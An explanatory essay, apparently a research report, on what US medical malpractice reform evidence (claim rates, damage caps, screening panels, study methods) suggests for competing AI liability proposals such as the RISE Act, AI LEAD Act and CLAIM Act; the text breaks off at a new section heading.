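# What medical malpractice reform predicts about liability for harms caused by AI

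## How malpractice claims work and what the reforms change

Medical malpractice is careless treatment by a doctor, nurse or hospital that injures a patient. In the United States the patient can sue under tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation for wrongs done to them. Since the mid-1970s state legislatures have changed the rules for these suits several times, capping the sums that courts may award, sending claims to panels for an opinion before trial, and adding steps that a patient must complete before suing. Economists, doctors and lawyers have been measuring the results ever since. Their work is now also useful to legislators who must decide who pays when an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone, because several of the rules they could adopt have already been tried on doctors in at least one state.

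The most important part of that record is deterrence, the prevention of harm by the prospect of having to pay for it. A rule that makes lawsuits cheaper and rarer can still be a bad one if hospitals then take less care. Judging this requires knowing how a claim gets from injury to payment, since each reform acts at a particular point in that process.

### What the patient must prove, and who pays

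The patient has to prove negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. In medicine, reasonable care means care that meets the professional standard. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) divides the proof into four elements: the doctor had a duty to treat or care for the patient (duty), the doctor fell short of professional standards (breach), that failure led to the injury (causation), and the injury brought losses that a court can redress (damage).

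A radiologist who overlooks a tumour on a scan has breached the standard of care if a competent colleague would have seen it. But if the cancer was already untreatable, there is no causation because the oversight did not change the outcome, and the patient receives no compensation. In the United States, lay jurors usually decide such questions by weighing testimony from experts each side has hired. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* compares this with Germany, where courts routinely appoint independent experts.

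A patient who proves all four elements can recover economic damages for measurable losses, such as wages and the cost of care, and noneconomic damages for pain, suffering and loss of companionship. Juries can also award punitive damages to punish the defendant.

Few patients sue without a lawyer, and the lawyer usually works for a contingency fee, which is a share of the award if the patient wins or settles and nothing otherwise. The review *Defensive Medicine* reports that this share is 35–40% of the award after costs, which the lawyer often pays up front. Because lawyers risk their own time and money on a malpractice case, they will turn down a valid claim if it is too small to repay the work.

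Malpractice defendants are usually insured. Michelle Mello's primer for the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, *Understanding Medical Malpractice Insurance* (2006), explains that, unlike car insurers, malpractice insurers generally price a doctor's policy by specialty and location, so a surgeon with several claims may pay the same premium as a colleague with none. Insurers have tried experience rating, which sets each premium by the insured party's own record, but it failed because one doctor's claims over a few years are too erratic to predict the next ones. Hospitals have steadier records, but these usually determine no more than a quarter of a hospital's premium. A claim takes four to five years to resolve on average, and only about 40 cents of each premium dollar reaches an injured patient.

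Most claims end without payment. *High and low-risk specialties experience with the U.S. medical malpractice system* (Carroll and Buddenbaum, 2013) examined 142,336 claims that insurers closed between 1985 and 2008. In specialties with a high risk of suits, such as obstetrics and general surgery, 33% of claims led to a payment, which averaged $315,314 in 2008 dollars. In lower-risk fields such as pediatrics and family practice, the figures were 28% and $267,146. Patients dropped or courts dismissed 60–66% of claims, and only 6–7% went to trial.

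### Expected liability

These steps combine into one quantity, the amount that a careless provider can expect to pay for an injury:

expected liability = chance of a claim × chance that the claim is paid × size of the payment

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hospitals in a state cause 1,000 negligent injuries in a year. If 3% of the injured patients file claims and 30% of those claims succeed, 30 patients claim and 9 are paid. At $400,000 each, the payments total $3.6 million. That averages $3,600 per negligent injury, less than 1% of what each of the nine patients receives.

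The last two numbers in the example are fairly close to what Carroll and Buddenbaum found. The first is if anything a little high, though it may look implausibly low.

The Harvard Medical Practice Study looked for injuries in hospital records, whether or not anyone had complained. For *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991) drew a random sample of 30,121 records from 51 New York hospitals for 1984. Nurses and records analysts screened every file, and two physicians independently read each of the roughly 7,700 files that the screeners passed on. The physicians recorded an "adverse event" where treatment, rather than the disease, had caused an injury that prolonged the hospital stay or left a disability at discharge. They found adverse events in 3.7% of stays and attributed 27.6% of those events to negligence. Scaled up to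 the whole state, this gave an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries that year, 6,895 of them fatal.

Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991), in *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, matched the same sample to New York's malpractice claims. Of 280 patients with a negligent injury, 8 had claimed. Weighted to represent the whole state, the share who claimed was 1.53% (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.2%). Statewide there was one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries, or 13%. This ratio is higher than the share of victims who claimed because most of the claims in the sample came from patients in whose records the physicians had found no negligent injury.

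New York in the 1980s was litigious and in an insurance crisis, so the result might not have held elsewhere. In *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000) repeated the exercise on 14,700 records from 1992 in two calmer states. They found 161 negligent injuries, 4 of which led to a claim. The estimated claim rate was 2.5% (interval 0.1 to 4.9), rising to 3.8% for injuries that caused significant or major disability. The reviewers found no negligence in 14 of the 18 claims in the sample. In England, 4% of harmed patients claim, according to a National Audit Office estimate cited in *Understanding the factors that shape patient choices in bringing a claim*.

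In the Utah and Colorado data, 4 of 161 patients with a negligent injury made a claim (2.5%), compared with 4 of 426 whose injury involved no negligence (0.9%) and 10 of about 14,000 with no injury from treatment (less than 0.1%). Injury seems to raise the chance of a claim far more than negligence does, although the gap between the two injured groups could be luck, since each had only four claims. This matters for deterrence because the incentive to take care depends on how much more a careless doctor can expect to pay than a careful one. That difference shrinks when patients make claims against careful doctors and when patients injured by negligence make no claim.

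All these figures depend on physicians' judgments of negligence, which are not very reliable. The New York reviewers agreed on negligence in 93% of the files they read twice, but negligence is rare, so two reviewers would agree on most files by chance. Kappa, a statistic that discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.24. Studdert and colleagues respond by citing a ten-year follow-up of New York cases that went to litigation, in which the reviewers' verdicts closely matched those of the insurers' own experts in all but 3 of 46 cases. The reviewers' errors would also have to be very large for the true figure to be a majority rather than 2%.

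Injured patients who don't claim also differ from those who do. In Colorado, Studdert and colleagues compared the two groups among patients injured by negligence. The odds of not claiming were seven times as high for patients aged 75 or over as for adults under 45, and about three and a half times as high for patients on Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for the old and the poor, as for the privately insured. Studdert and colleagues attribute much of this to the contingency fee. Lost earnings make up a large part of many awards, so a lawyer paid a share of the award earns more from clients who had earnings to lose.

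### The insurance crises

Legislators passed the reforms because doctors' insurance had become expensive or impossible to buy, not because of findings like these. In *Medical Malpractice Insurance and Health Reform*, a report for Congress, Fernandez, Webel and Chu (2010) count three such insurance crises, in the mid-1970s, the mid-1980s and the early 2000s.

In the first, several insurers left the market and doctors founded mutual companies to replace them. In the second, doctors could generally still find cover, but at sharply higher prices. In the third, insurers left and prices rose sharply. St. Paul, the largest malpractice carrier, which covered 9% of the country's doctors, announced in December 2001 that it would stop selling the insurance.

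Doctors, hospitals and insurers blamed lawsuits for each malpractice insurance crisis, and the federal health department (HHS) took their side in its *Update on the Medical Litigation Crisis*. Lawyers and consumer groups blamed the insurance cycle, in which insurers compete for business and charge too little in good years, then raise prices or leave the market when their reserves run short. Mello's primer finds some truth in both accounts. The number and size of claims surged before the first two crises, but the number of paid claims was flat before the third. The average payment grew 52% after inflation between 1991 and 2003, but only 6% between 2000 and 2003, when premiums were rising sharply.

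Fernandez and colleagues note that every crisis faded within a few years, when premium increases slowed. Another may be coming. Courtemanche and Garuccio report rising premiums and a renewed campaign for reform by the American Medical Association in late 2025.

### What each reform alters

A damage cap is a legal maximum on some or all of the money a court may award. Caps usually limit only noneconomic damages, not compensation for lost wages and medical bills, so they most affect people whose loss is mostly suffering, such as a retired patient with no wages to lose. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe several less prominent rules that also affect payment. Some states let a jury hear that the patient's health insurer has already covered part of the loss. Some turn a lump sum into instalments. Others limit "joint and several liability", under which a patient can collect the whole award from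 any one of several defendants. Since 2005, a West Virginia defendant with 30% of the fault or less has not had to pay the other defendants' shares. Connecticut limits the lawyer's share of the award to a third of the first $300,000 and progressively smaller percentages above that.

Three procedural reforms affect whether and when a patient brings a claim. Screening panels give an opinion on a claim's merit before the claim can go to trial. Certificate-of-merit rules require the patient's lawyer to state, at or near filing, that the claim has a reasonable basis, usually with an expert's backing. Pre-suit notice rules require the patient to notify the defendant and wait a set time before suing.

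Under disclosure-and-offer programmes, the hospital tells the patient about the harm, investigates it, and offers payment if care was poor, so the patient no longer has to suspect a mistake and find a lawyer to learn of it.

Two further schemes change what the patient has to prove. A safe harbour protects a defendant who met a stated standard, such as a published treatment guideline, from some or all liability. A no-fault fund pays injured people without requiring proof that anyone was careless.

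The formula shows why these differences matter. Suppose the state in the earlier example adopts a cap that halves the average payment, to $200,000. (Estimates for real caps range from no effect to a cut of about half.) If nothing else changed, expected liability would also fall by half, from $3,600 to $1,800 per injury. But the cap also lowers the lawyer's expected fee. At a 35% fee and a 30% chance of success, a $400,000 case was worth $42,000 to the lawyer on average. If preparing it costs $30,000, the lawyer takes it. After the cap, the same case is worth $21,000, and the lawyer declines. If claiming drops from 3% to 2% of injuries as a result, 1,000 injuries lead to 20 claims and 6 payments of $200,000. That comes to $1.2 million, or $1,200 per injury, which is two-thirds less than before the cap.

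If a precaution costs a hospital $2,500 for each injury it prevents, the savings in liability alone would cover that cost before the cap but not after it.

A panel that stopped only baseless claims, by contrast, would leave the $3,600 unchanged, since it comes entirely from negligent injuries. Careful doctors would save money, which would widen the gap between them and careless ones. A panel that also led patients with good claims to give up would lower the $3,600. Whether real panels also do this is an empirical question. Disclosure could even raise expected liability, because some patients would learn that they had a claim when they otherwise would not have known.

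Insurance weakens all of these incentives. If premiums don't depend on a doctor's record, the $3,600 is spread across everyone in the specialty, and the careless doctor suffers mainly from lost time, stress and damage to their reputation. A hospital that insures itself, as many now do, pays the full amount.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

The standard way to measure a reform's effect is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a law with the change over the same period in places that did not. Suppose State A adopts a cap and its claims per 100 doctors fall from 16 to 11, while those in State B, which has no cap, fall from 12 to 9. Claims fell by 5 in State A and by 3 in State B, so the estimated effect of the cap is the extra fall of 2. Comparing only the later figures, 11 and 9, would suggest that caps increase claims. The estimate depends on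 the assumption that claims in State A would also have fallen by 3 without the cap.

That assumption may fail when a state passes its reform during a crisis. Suppose State A's normal level was 11, and the 16 came from a bad year that frightened its legislators into acting. Claims would then have fallen back by 5 without any law, but the method would still attribute a drop of 2 to the cap. States do tend to act when litigation is high. *What Drives Tort Reform Legislation?* (Deng and Zanjani, 2018) found that the level of litigation was the most important predictor of when states passed reforms between 1971 and 2005, ahead of party control.

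Born and Karl (2016), in *The Effect of Tort Reform on Medical Malpractice Insurance Market Trends*, studied insurers in states that did not cap noneconomic damages until the mid-2000s. In the years before the caps, losses and premiums were not climbing steadily, and there were weak signs that they had begun to improve. After the caps, losses fell by about 7% a year. Born and Karl accept that caps lower insurers' losses, but they doubt that caps rescue a market in decline, since these markets were not in decline when the caps were adopted.

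Estimates can also be misleading when states adopt laws in different years. Suppose State A adopts a cap in 1986, and claims fall by 1 per 100 doctors every year as lawyers gradually give up malpractice work. State C adopts the same cap in 1989, and its claims also fall by 1 in the first year. Comparing State C with State A would suggest that the cap did nothing, because claims fell equally in both. Goodman-Bacon (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, proved that the usual regression is a weighted average of all such two-group comparisons, including the misleading ones, and is biased when a law's effect changes over time.

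Most malpractice studies predate this result, and Courtemanche and Garuccio say that the literature rarely deals with it. The older estimates are not necessarily wrong. *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) shows that if the effect unfolds the same way in early and late adopters, the two-way fixed effects regression is likely to be unbiased and considerably more precise than the newer methods, which discard data.

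Avraham (2007), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Tort Reforms*, found that researchers had often matched cases to the wrong law. They used the filing date, but the date of injury usually decides which rules apply. They also overlooked that when a court strikes down a damages cap, as Wisconsin's supreme court did in 2005, pending cases are freed from it as well as future ones. These mistakes put uncapped cases in the capped group, which tends to hide any effect of the cap.

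Even with the dates right, a cap may change little while a court could still strike it down. Avraham suspects that some lawyers delay settling in the hope that this will happen, and Grace and Leverty argue that insurers who expect it have little reason to change their behaviour until the courts have ruled.

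## Four positions on AI liability and what each takes from malpractice

Few people arguing over AI liability cite the malpractice studies, but many of their claims depend on effects those studies tried to measure. Some expect lawsuits to keep useful products off the market, as doctors and insurers said of malpractice suits. Others expect firms to take less care if their victims cannot sue.

American law currently has no special rule for most injuries caused by AI systems, so injured people have to rely on ordinary tort law. They usually sue for negligence or under product liability, which makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes, in some cases without proof of carelessness. The defendant may be the developer (the firm that builds an AI system), the deployer (the firm or person that puts it to use), or both. If a hospital buys software that reads scans,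 the software company is the developer and the hospital is the deployer.

The Trump administration prefers this existing law to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Legal experts are less sure that the law can guarantee safety. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or on who pays when a model's behaviour depends on both its developer and its user. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. Gabriel Weil, a University of Houston law professor quoted by Stanciuc,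 warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

The proposals for changing this fall into four groups, though some politicians support more than one of them.

### Limit liability so that firms can build and insure

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 to protect developers of AI tools used by doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals. Her office argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that developers run legal risks even when trained people use their tools responsibly, and that differences between states create "legal uncertainty that discourages investment in professional-grade AI". Lummis says the bill does not grant "blanket immunity", because developers would have to publish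 information about their products and professionals would still answer for their own advice.

The *RISE Act of 2025* would still give developers wide immunity. A developer would not be liable for its product's errors when a licensed professional was using the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results and limitations, and the model specification, which contains the instructions that set its basic behaviour. It could redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if it gave a reason for each redaction. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. A developer that took more than 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version, or after discovering a serious new fault, would lose protection for harm caused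 by the delay. Where the immunity applied, it would override state-law claims, except those for fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

These conditions all concern disclosure and set no standard of quality. The bill's definition of an "error" includes false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, and failing to guard against foreseeable harm is close to what courts mean by negligence. Suppose a developer accurately reports that its scan-reading software misses one tumour in ten, when a cheap fix would make it one in twenty. Today, a patient whose tumour the software missed might have a good negligence claim against the developer. Under the RISE Act, the developer would be immune unless a court found it reckless not to make the fix.

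The patient could still sue the radiologist, but that would be an ordinary malpractice claim, subject to whatever cap, panel or certificate requirement the state imposes. Malpractice caps generally protect health care providers, not software companies, so in a state with a cap the bill would leave some patients able to sue only the defendant whose damages are capped. It would also leave the radiologist to answer for a fault that the developer was better placed to fix.

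Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the White House in 2025, asks more of developers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that the government license private bodies to certify the developers of the most capable models. Developers that chose to join would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue the criminal but not the developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls this kind of exchange a "carrot" in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025). The idea is that a firm can be open about its practices if it has no reason to fear that a plaintiff's lawyer will use them in court.

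To support these plans, the malpractice record would have to show that limits on liability made insurance cheaper, kept doctors and insurers in business, and caused patients no extra harm. Even then the support would be partial and wouldn't show that immunity is safe, because immunity reduces liability much more than a cap does. In the earlier example, a cap on damages reduced the hospital's expected liability from $3,600 to $1,200 per negligent injury, while immunity would reduce the developer's to almost nothing.

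### Make firms pay for the harm they cause

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Hawley says parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and asks, "Why should AI be treated any differently?" Durbin expects that opening the courts "will force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". Both quotes come from *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2025).

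The *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let injured people, alone or as a class, sue a developer in federal court. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could sue too. The bill offers four grounds:

- careless design;
- careless failure to give adequate instructions or warnings;
- an express promise about the product that turned out to be untrue;
- a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse.

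On the last ground the developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care". Lawyers call this strict liability.

In a design claim, the claimant normally has to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. That could be expensive with a large AI model, since the claimant's experts would have to show that a differently trained model would have behaved better. The bill attaches this requirement to the negligence ground, and a court would have to decide whether it also applies to the defect ground. If it doesn't, claimants could avoid it by suing on the defect ground instead. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that nobody designed the harmful behaviour, because the bill defines "design" to include "unexpected skills or behaviors".

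Developers would not have to warn of obvious risks or of risks that nobody could have foreseen at the time, though a court must presume that a risk was not obvious to a user under 18. They would not be strictly liable for harm that came solely from a change a deployer made without their authority. Compliance with a safety regulation would count in the developer's favour but would not defeat the claim, which is the bill's biggest difference from a safe harbour.

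Deployers, such as hospitals, would mostly avoid liability. A court would have to dismiss a hospital from the suit if the developer was present and able to pay, unless the hospital had substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the hospital would be liable in its place and could then try to recover the money from the developer.

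The bill would also make it more worthwhile for lawyers to take the kind of good claim they turn down in malpractice, because a claimant could recover legal fees and costs as well as damages. In the earlier example, a lawyer refused a $200,000 case because it was worth $21,000 on average and cost $30,000 to prepare. If the lawyer also had a 30% chance of recovering that $30,000, the case would be worth another $9,000 on average and would just break even. Firms could not use their terms of service to make users waive these rights or give up access to a particular court, which would probably rule out compulsory arbitration. The American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' organisation that also fights malpractice caps, supports the bill, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee.

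The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) raises two objections to the bill. Product liability depends on whether a product was defective when the maker sold it, which is hard to determine for a system that keeps learning. The bill would also apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over an earlier injury. This might be fair to victims, but it cannot deter conduct that has already happened.

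Some supporters of suits want to go further. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote a model bill for state legislatures that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Several developers in the chain would be jointly and severally liable, the rule that West Virginia cut back for malpractice. The institute also wrote a product liability version, which covers deployers too and would cancel contracts that shift a developer's liability onto its business customers.

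The case for strict liability depends on how well courts can recognise carelessness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can spend $5 million on testing and reduce the injuries its product causes from 10 to 2, each costing $1 million. If courts always recognised carelessness, the developer would pay $10 million in damages without testing and nothing with it, so it would test. But if courts found fault in half of all claims whether or not the developer tested, it would pay $5 million without testing and $1 million with it. Testing would save less than it cost, so the developer would skip it. Under strict liability, the developer would pay $10 million without testing and $2 million with it, so testing would save $8 million and be worth doing. It is extreme to assume that courts are this bad at judging fault. Still, the physicians in the New York study often disagreed about which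 doctors had been negligent, even with a century of medical practice to go by, and reasonable care in training an AI model has a much shorter history.

Weil goes further still in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No firm can pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, and its developer has $50 billion in assets and insurance. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer can never pay more than $50 billion, so its expected liability is only $50 million, or 1% of the harm. Weil would therefore have courts collect money earlier. When a model causes a smaller injury in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance and would treat training and releasing advanced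 AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, which is already subject to strict liability.

Everyone in this camp needs the malpractice record to show that doctors took less care when their liability was reduced. The low claim rates in New York, Utah and Colorado also help them, because they suggest that the system's usual fault is too few claims. A finding that doctors took no less care after a cap on damages would weaken their case but not defeat it, because insurance shielded most doctors from the full cost of their mistakes, and an uninsured developer would have no such protection. The strength of that reply depends on how developers insure themselves. Compulsory insurance, which Weil favours, could shield them as it shielded doctors unless insurers set premiums by each firm's own risk.

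### Move claims out of the ordinary courts

When a radiologist follows a mistaken AI reading, the patient may have to sue the radiologist, the hospital and the developer together, and each will have experts to blame the other two. Supporters of compensation funds and special tribunals want to spare patients this dispute. Maliha, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine*, published in the *Milbank Quarterly*, that current liability law encourages neither safe use of medical AI nor innovation. They discuss special courts and no-fault schemes as one remedy, alongside changes to the standard of care, insurance, agreements between firms about who pays, and regulation. The United States already compensates some vaccine injuries through a no-fault scheme, and Florida and Virginia do the same for certain birth injuries.

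A no-fault fund would remove disputes over carelessness but not over causation, since someone would still have to decide whether the mistaken reading made any difference. The fund would also have to separate injuries caused by AI-assisted treatment from those that would have happened with any treatment.

A compensation fund could avoid the delay and expense of malpractice suits, but a developer who pays a flat contribution into it has no reason to prevent the next injury. Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) tries to solve this problem for catastrophic risks, which private insurers could not cover, by requiring developers to buy insurance from the government. Fees would depend on how dangerous experts judged each developer's systems to be, and the experts would be rewarded for honest answers. A safer developer would therefore pay less even before any accident had happened.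 Experience rating failed for doctors because their claims records were too erratic. Trout would use expert forecasts instead, but nobody knows whether forecasts of rare AI disasters would be any better.

None of the federal bills described here would set up a fund. The malpractice evidence useful for this position is about whether no-fault schemes are quicker and cheaper, whether they compensate more injured people, and whether hospitals in them remain as careful.

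### Set rules in advance

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that lawsuits or insurers will make AI safe. Their article *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) draws its evidence from computer security. They find that, contrary to what many people had hoped, fear of lawsuits did little to make firms protect customers' data, and insurers did little to make their clients improve security, even though insurers had to pay for breaches. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should set safety requirements directly.

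The Senate has been working on rules of this sort. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters account of talks in September between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill under discussion would give developers of the most capable models a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Who would run the safety tests was in dispute. In tort law, an injured person can sue for breach of a duty of care, but the negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether the bill would allow such suits or let only the government enforce the duty.

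Trahan, whose CLAIM Act would widen liability, also helped write a plan to regulate AI before harm occurs. In June 2026 she and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office, large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents, and submit to outside audits, and would face civil penalties if they failed to comply. Supporting both bills is consistent, because rules can prevent harms that no victim could prove in court, and lawsuits can address harms that the rules did not anticipate.

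People who want to rely mainly on rules and people who want to limit liability both need the malpractice record to show that doctors' behaviour changed little when liability did. If caps had no effect on injuries, Lummis could argue that suits are an expense with no benefit, and Schwarcz and Wolff could argue that the government must prevent the harms that suits don't. The finding would weaken the case for widening liability, but it would not show whether immunity or regulation is better.

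### Where the bills stand

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), current to 3 August, lists only one enacted federal AI statute, which concerns sexual images published without consent. The table lists the bills that deal most directly with lawsuits, including the Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking by AI agents, which Graham (2026) describes in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

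| Bill | Who could sue, or would lose the right to | What would protect the developer | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (Lummis) | Clients of a licensed professional could no longer sue the developer over the AI product's errors | Publishing and updating the required documents; no protection for recklessness | In the Senate Commerce Committee since 12 June 2025; no cosponsors |
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin, Hawley) | Injured people, classes, and federal and state attorneys general could sue for careless design, missing warnings, broken promises or defects | No safer design available (design claims); unforeseeable or obvious risk (warning claims); another party's unauthorised change (defect claims) | In the Senate Judiciary Committee since 29 September 2025 |
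| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of AI agents would face civil and criminal liability for hacking | Reasonable limits on the model's hacking skills | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Third parties could sue developers for harm without proving carelessness | Reasonable care would not be a defence | Draft, October 2026 |

The RISE Act's supporters have had the least success. The American Institute of Physics' page on the bill lists no action after its introduction, and the immunity's proposed start date, 1 December 2025, has passed.

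Other drafts mix several of the four approaches. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a nearly 300-page discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act. Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, explains that it would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm and would bring AI liability closer to product liability. In September, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill as the most likely vehicle for legislation that year, but reported that negotiators disagreed over how far it should go.

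The fight over state law may matter as much as any of these bills. Tort law is mostly state law, so Congress could change who may sue an AI developer by overriding the states. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Legis1, *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*). In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review state AI laws and challenge some of them (Tech Policy Press, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Senate negotiators' bill would also override state AI laws. The Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

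How much tort law such a ban would remove depends on its wording. It would probably cover a state statute based on the Future of Life Institute's model, which names AI developers specifically. It probably would not cover ordinary negligence law, which applies to everyone. A California law falls somewhere in between. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law is specific to AI, but it governs what defendants may argue in court, not how anyone builds a model. The AI LEAD Act would leave such laws in place, since it would override state law only where the two conflict and would let states give stronger protection. The RISE Act would override state claims wherever its immunity applies.

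The administration's position has some tension in it. Bessent and Sacks want existing liability law to keep AI safe, but that is mainly state law, and the president is trying to reduce the states' authority over AI.

### Where the positions part

The four groups disagree partly about values, such as how much a victim's compensation is worth compared with a faster supply of new products. Studies of doctors can't settle that. They can help with several questions of fact on which the arguments depend:

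- Do limits on liability lower costs? Lummis's case assumes that they do, and that the saving reaches the firms that buy insurance and does not stay with the insurers. Supporters of suits can accept that caps reduce payments and still deny that premiums follow.

- Do gates, such as screening panels and certificates of merit, remove weak claims without discouraging good ones? Nearly everyone could accept a gate that did. One that discouraged both would be a limit on liability under another name.

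- Does weaker liability lead to more injuries? Hawley, Durbin, Trahan and Weil all need the answer to be yes. If it is no, either immunity or advance rules could follow, and the choice would depend on whether the harm is worth preventing by other means.

- Do limits keep suppliers in the market? Lummis predicts that developers will hold back professional tools without them. For doctors, the equivalent prediction is that they leave states with high liability or give up risky procedures, and return when a cap arrives.

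- Can payment be separated from blame without loss of care? Funds and special tribunals depend on this. So would any compulsory insurance scheme in which a careless developer paid the same premium as a careful one.

- Is AI enough like medicine for the answers to carry over? A surgeon's mistake injures one patient, and the surgeon usually has an insurer able to pay. A fault in a widely used model could injure thousands of people at once, and the catastrophes that worry Weil and the Senate negotiators would exceed any firm's means. On the other hand, a developer can correct a fault in every copy of its product, which no hospital can do with its doctors, so the threat of liability might work better on developers than it ever has in medicine.

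## Did damage caps reduce claims, payouts and insurance premiums?

Caps on noneconomic damages made paid malpractice claims rarer and smaller. Whether they also lowered insurance premiums is much less clear. Most older studies found that premiums fell after a cap, though by less than insurers' costs did, and the most recent study of cap adoptions found no drop in premiums. Lummis's argument for limiting liability depends on this effect on premiums.

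### Counting the studies

Courtemanche and Garuccio searched Google Scholar for studies of American malpractice reform and assembled more than 100 pieces of evidence. They call a study "causal" if it uses a design such as difference-in-differences, and "associational" if it only compares states that have a law with states that don't. The label "causal" refers only to the method, so a study with that label can still be wrong.

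Courtemanche and Garuccio's measure of malpractice risk combines the number of claims, the price of insurance and how exposed doctors say they feel. Of the 40 findings across all reforms and methods, 17 show lower risk, 19 show no effect and four show higher risk. Of the 23 causal findings, 13 show lower risk, eight show no effect and two show higher risk. Thirteen of these causal findings concern noneconomic caps or tort reform in general, which mostly means caps, and ten of them show lower risk while three show no effect. Of the ten causal findings on other reforms, three show lower risk, five show no effect and two show higher risk. Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps reduced doctors' malpractice risk and that the evidence on the other reforms is unclear.

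Counting how many studies find an effect is a crude way to judge whether a reform works. Suppose a cap really cuts premiums by 10%, and a typical study has a 40% chance of detecting an effect that small. About six in ten studies would then report no effect, and a reader who counted them would wrongly conclude that the cap probably did nothing. Courtemanche and Garuccio recognise this problem, so they word their conclusions loosely. They say that a reform helps in "at least some cases" if half the studies find a benefit and half find nothing.

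Counting findings also gives a 2% effect the same weight as a 50% effect, and it treats findings as independent when many come from the same few states in the same years. Two of the three null results on caps come from Charles Baum's 2020 study of laws passed between 2009 and 2016.

A grant from the Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review. Hospitals benefit from caps, which is a reason to check how the review classified its studies, and one classification is doubtful. *How Do Insurers Price Medical Malpractice Insurance?* (Black, Traczynski and Udalova, 2022) reported that cap adoption "predicts higher premia", but the review counted it as the third null result. Counting it as an increase in risk would make the split for caps ten reductions, two null results and one increase. The evidence that caps reduced claims would be unaffected, but the evidence on premiums would look weaker,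 since the favourable results come mainly from older papers.

### Fewer claims

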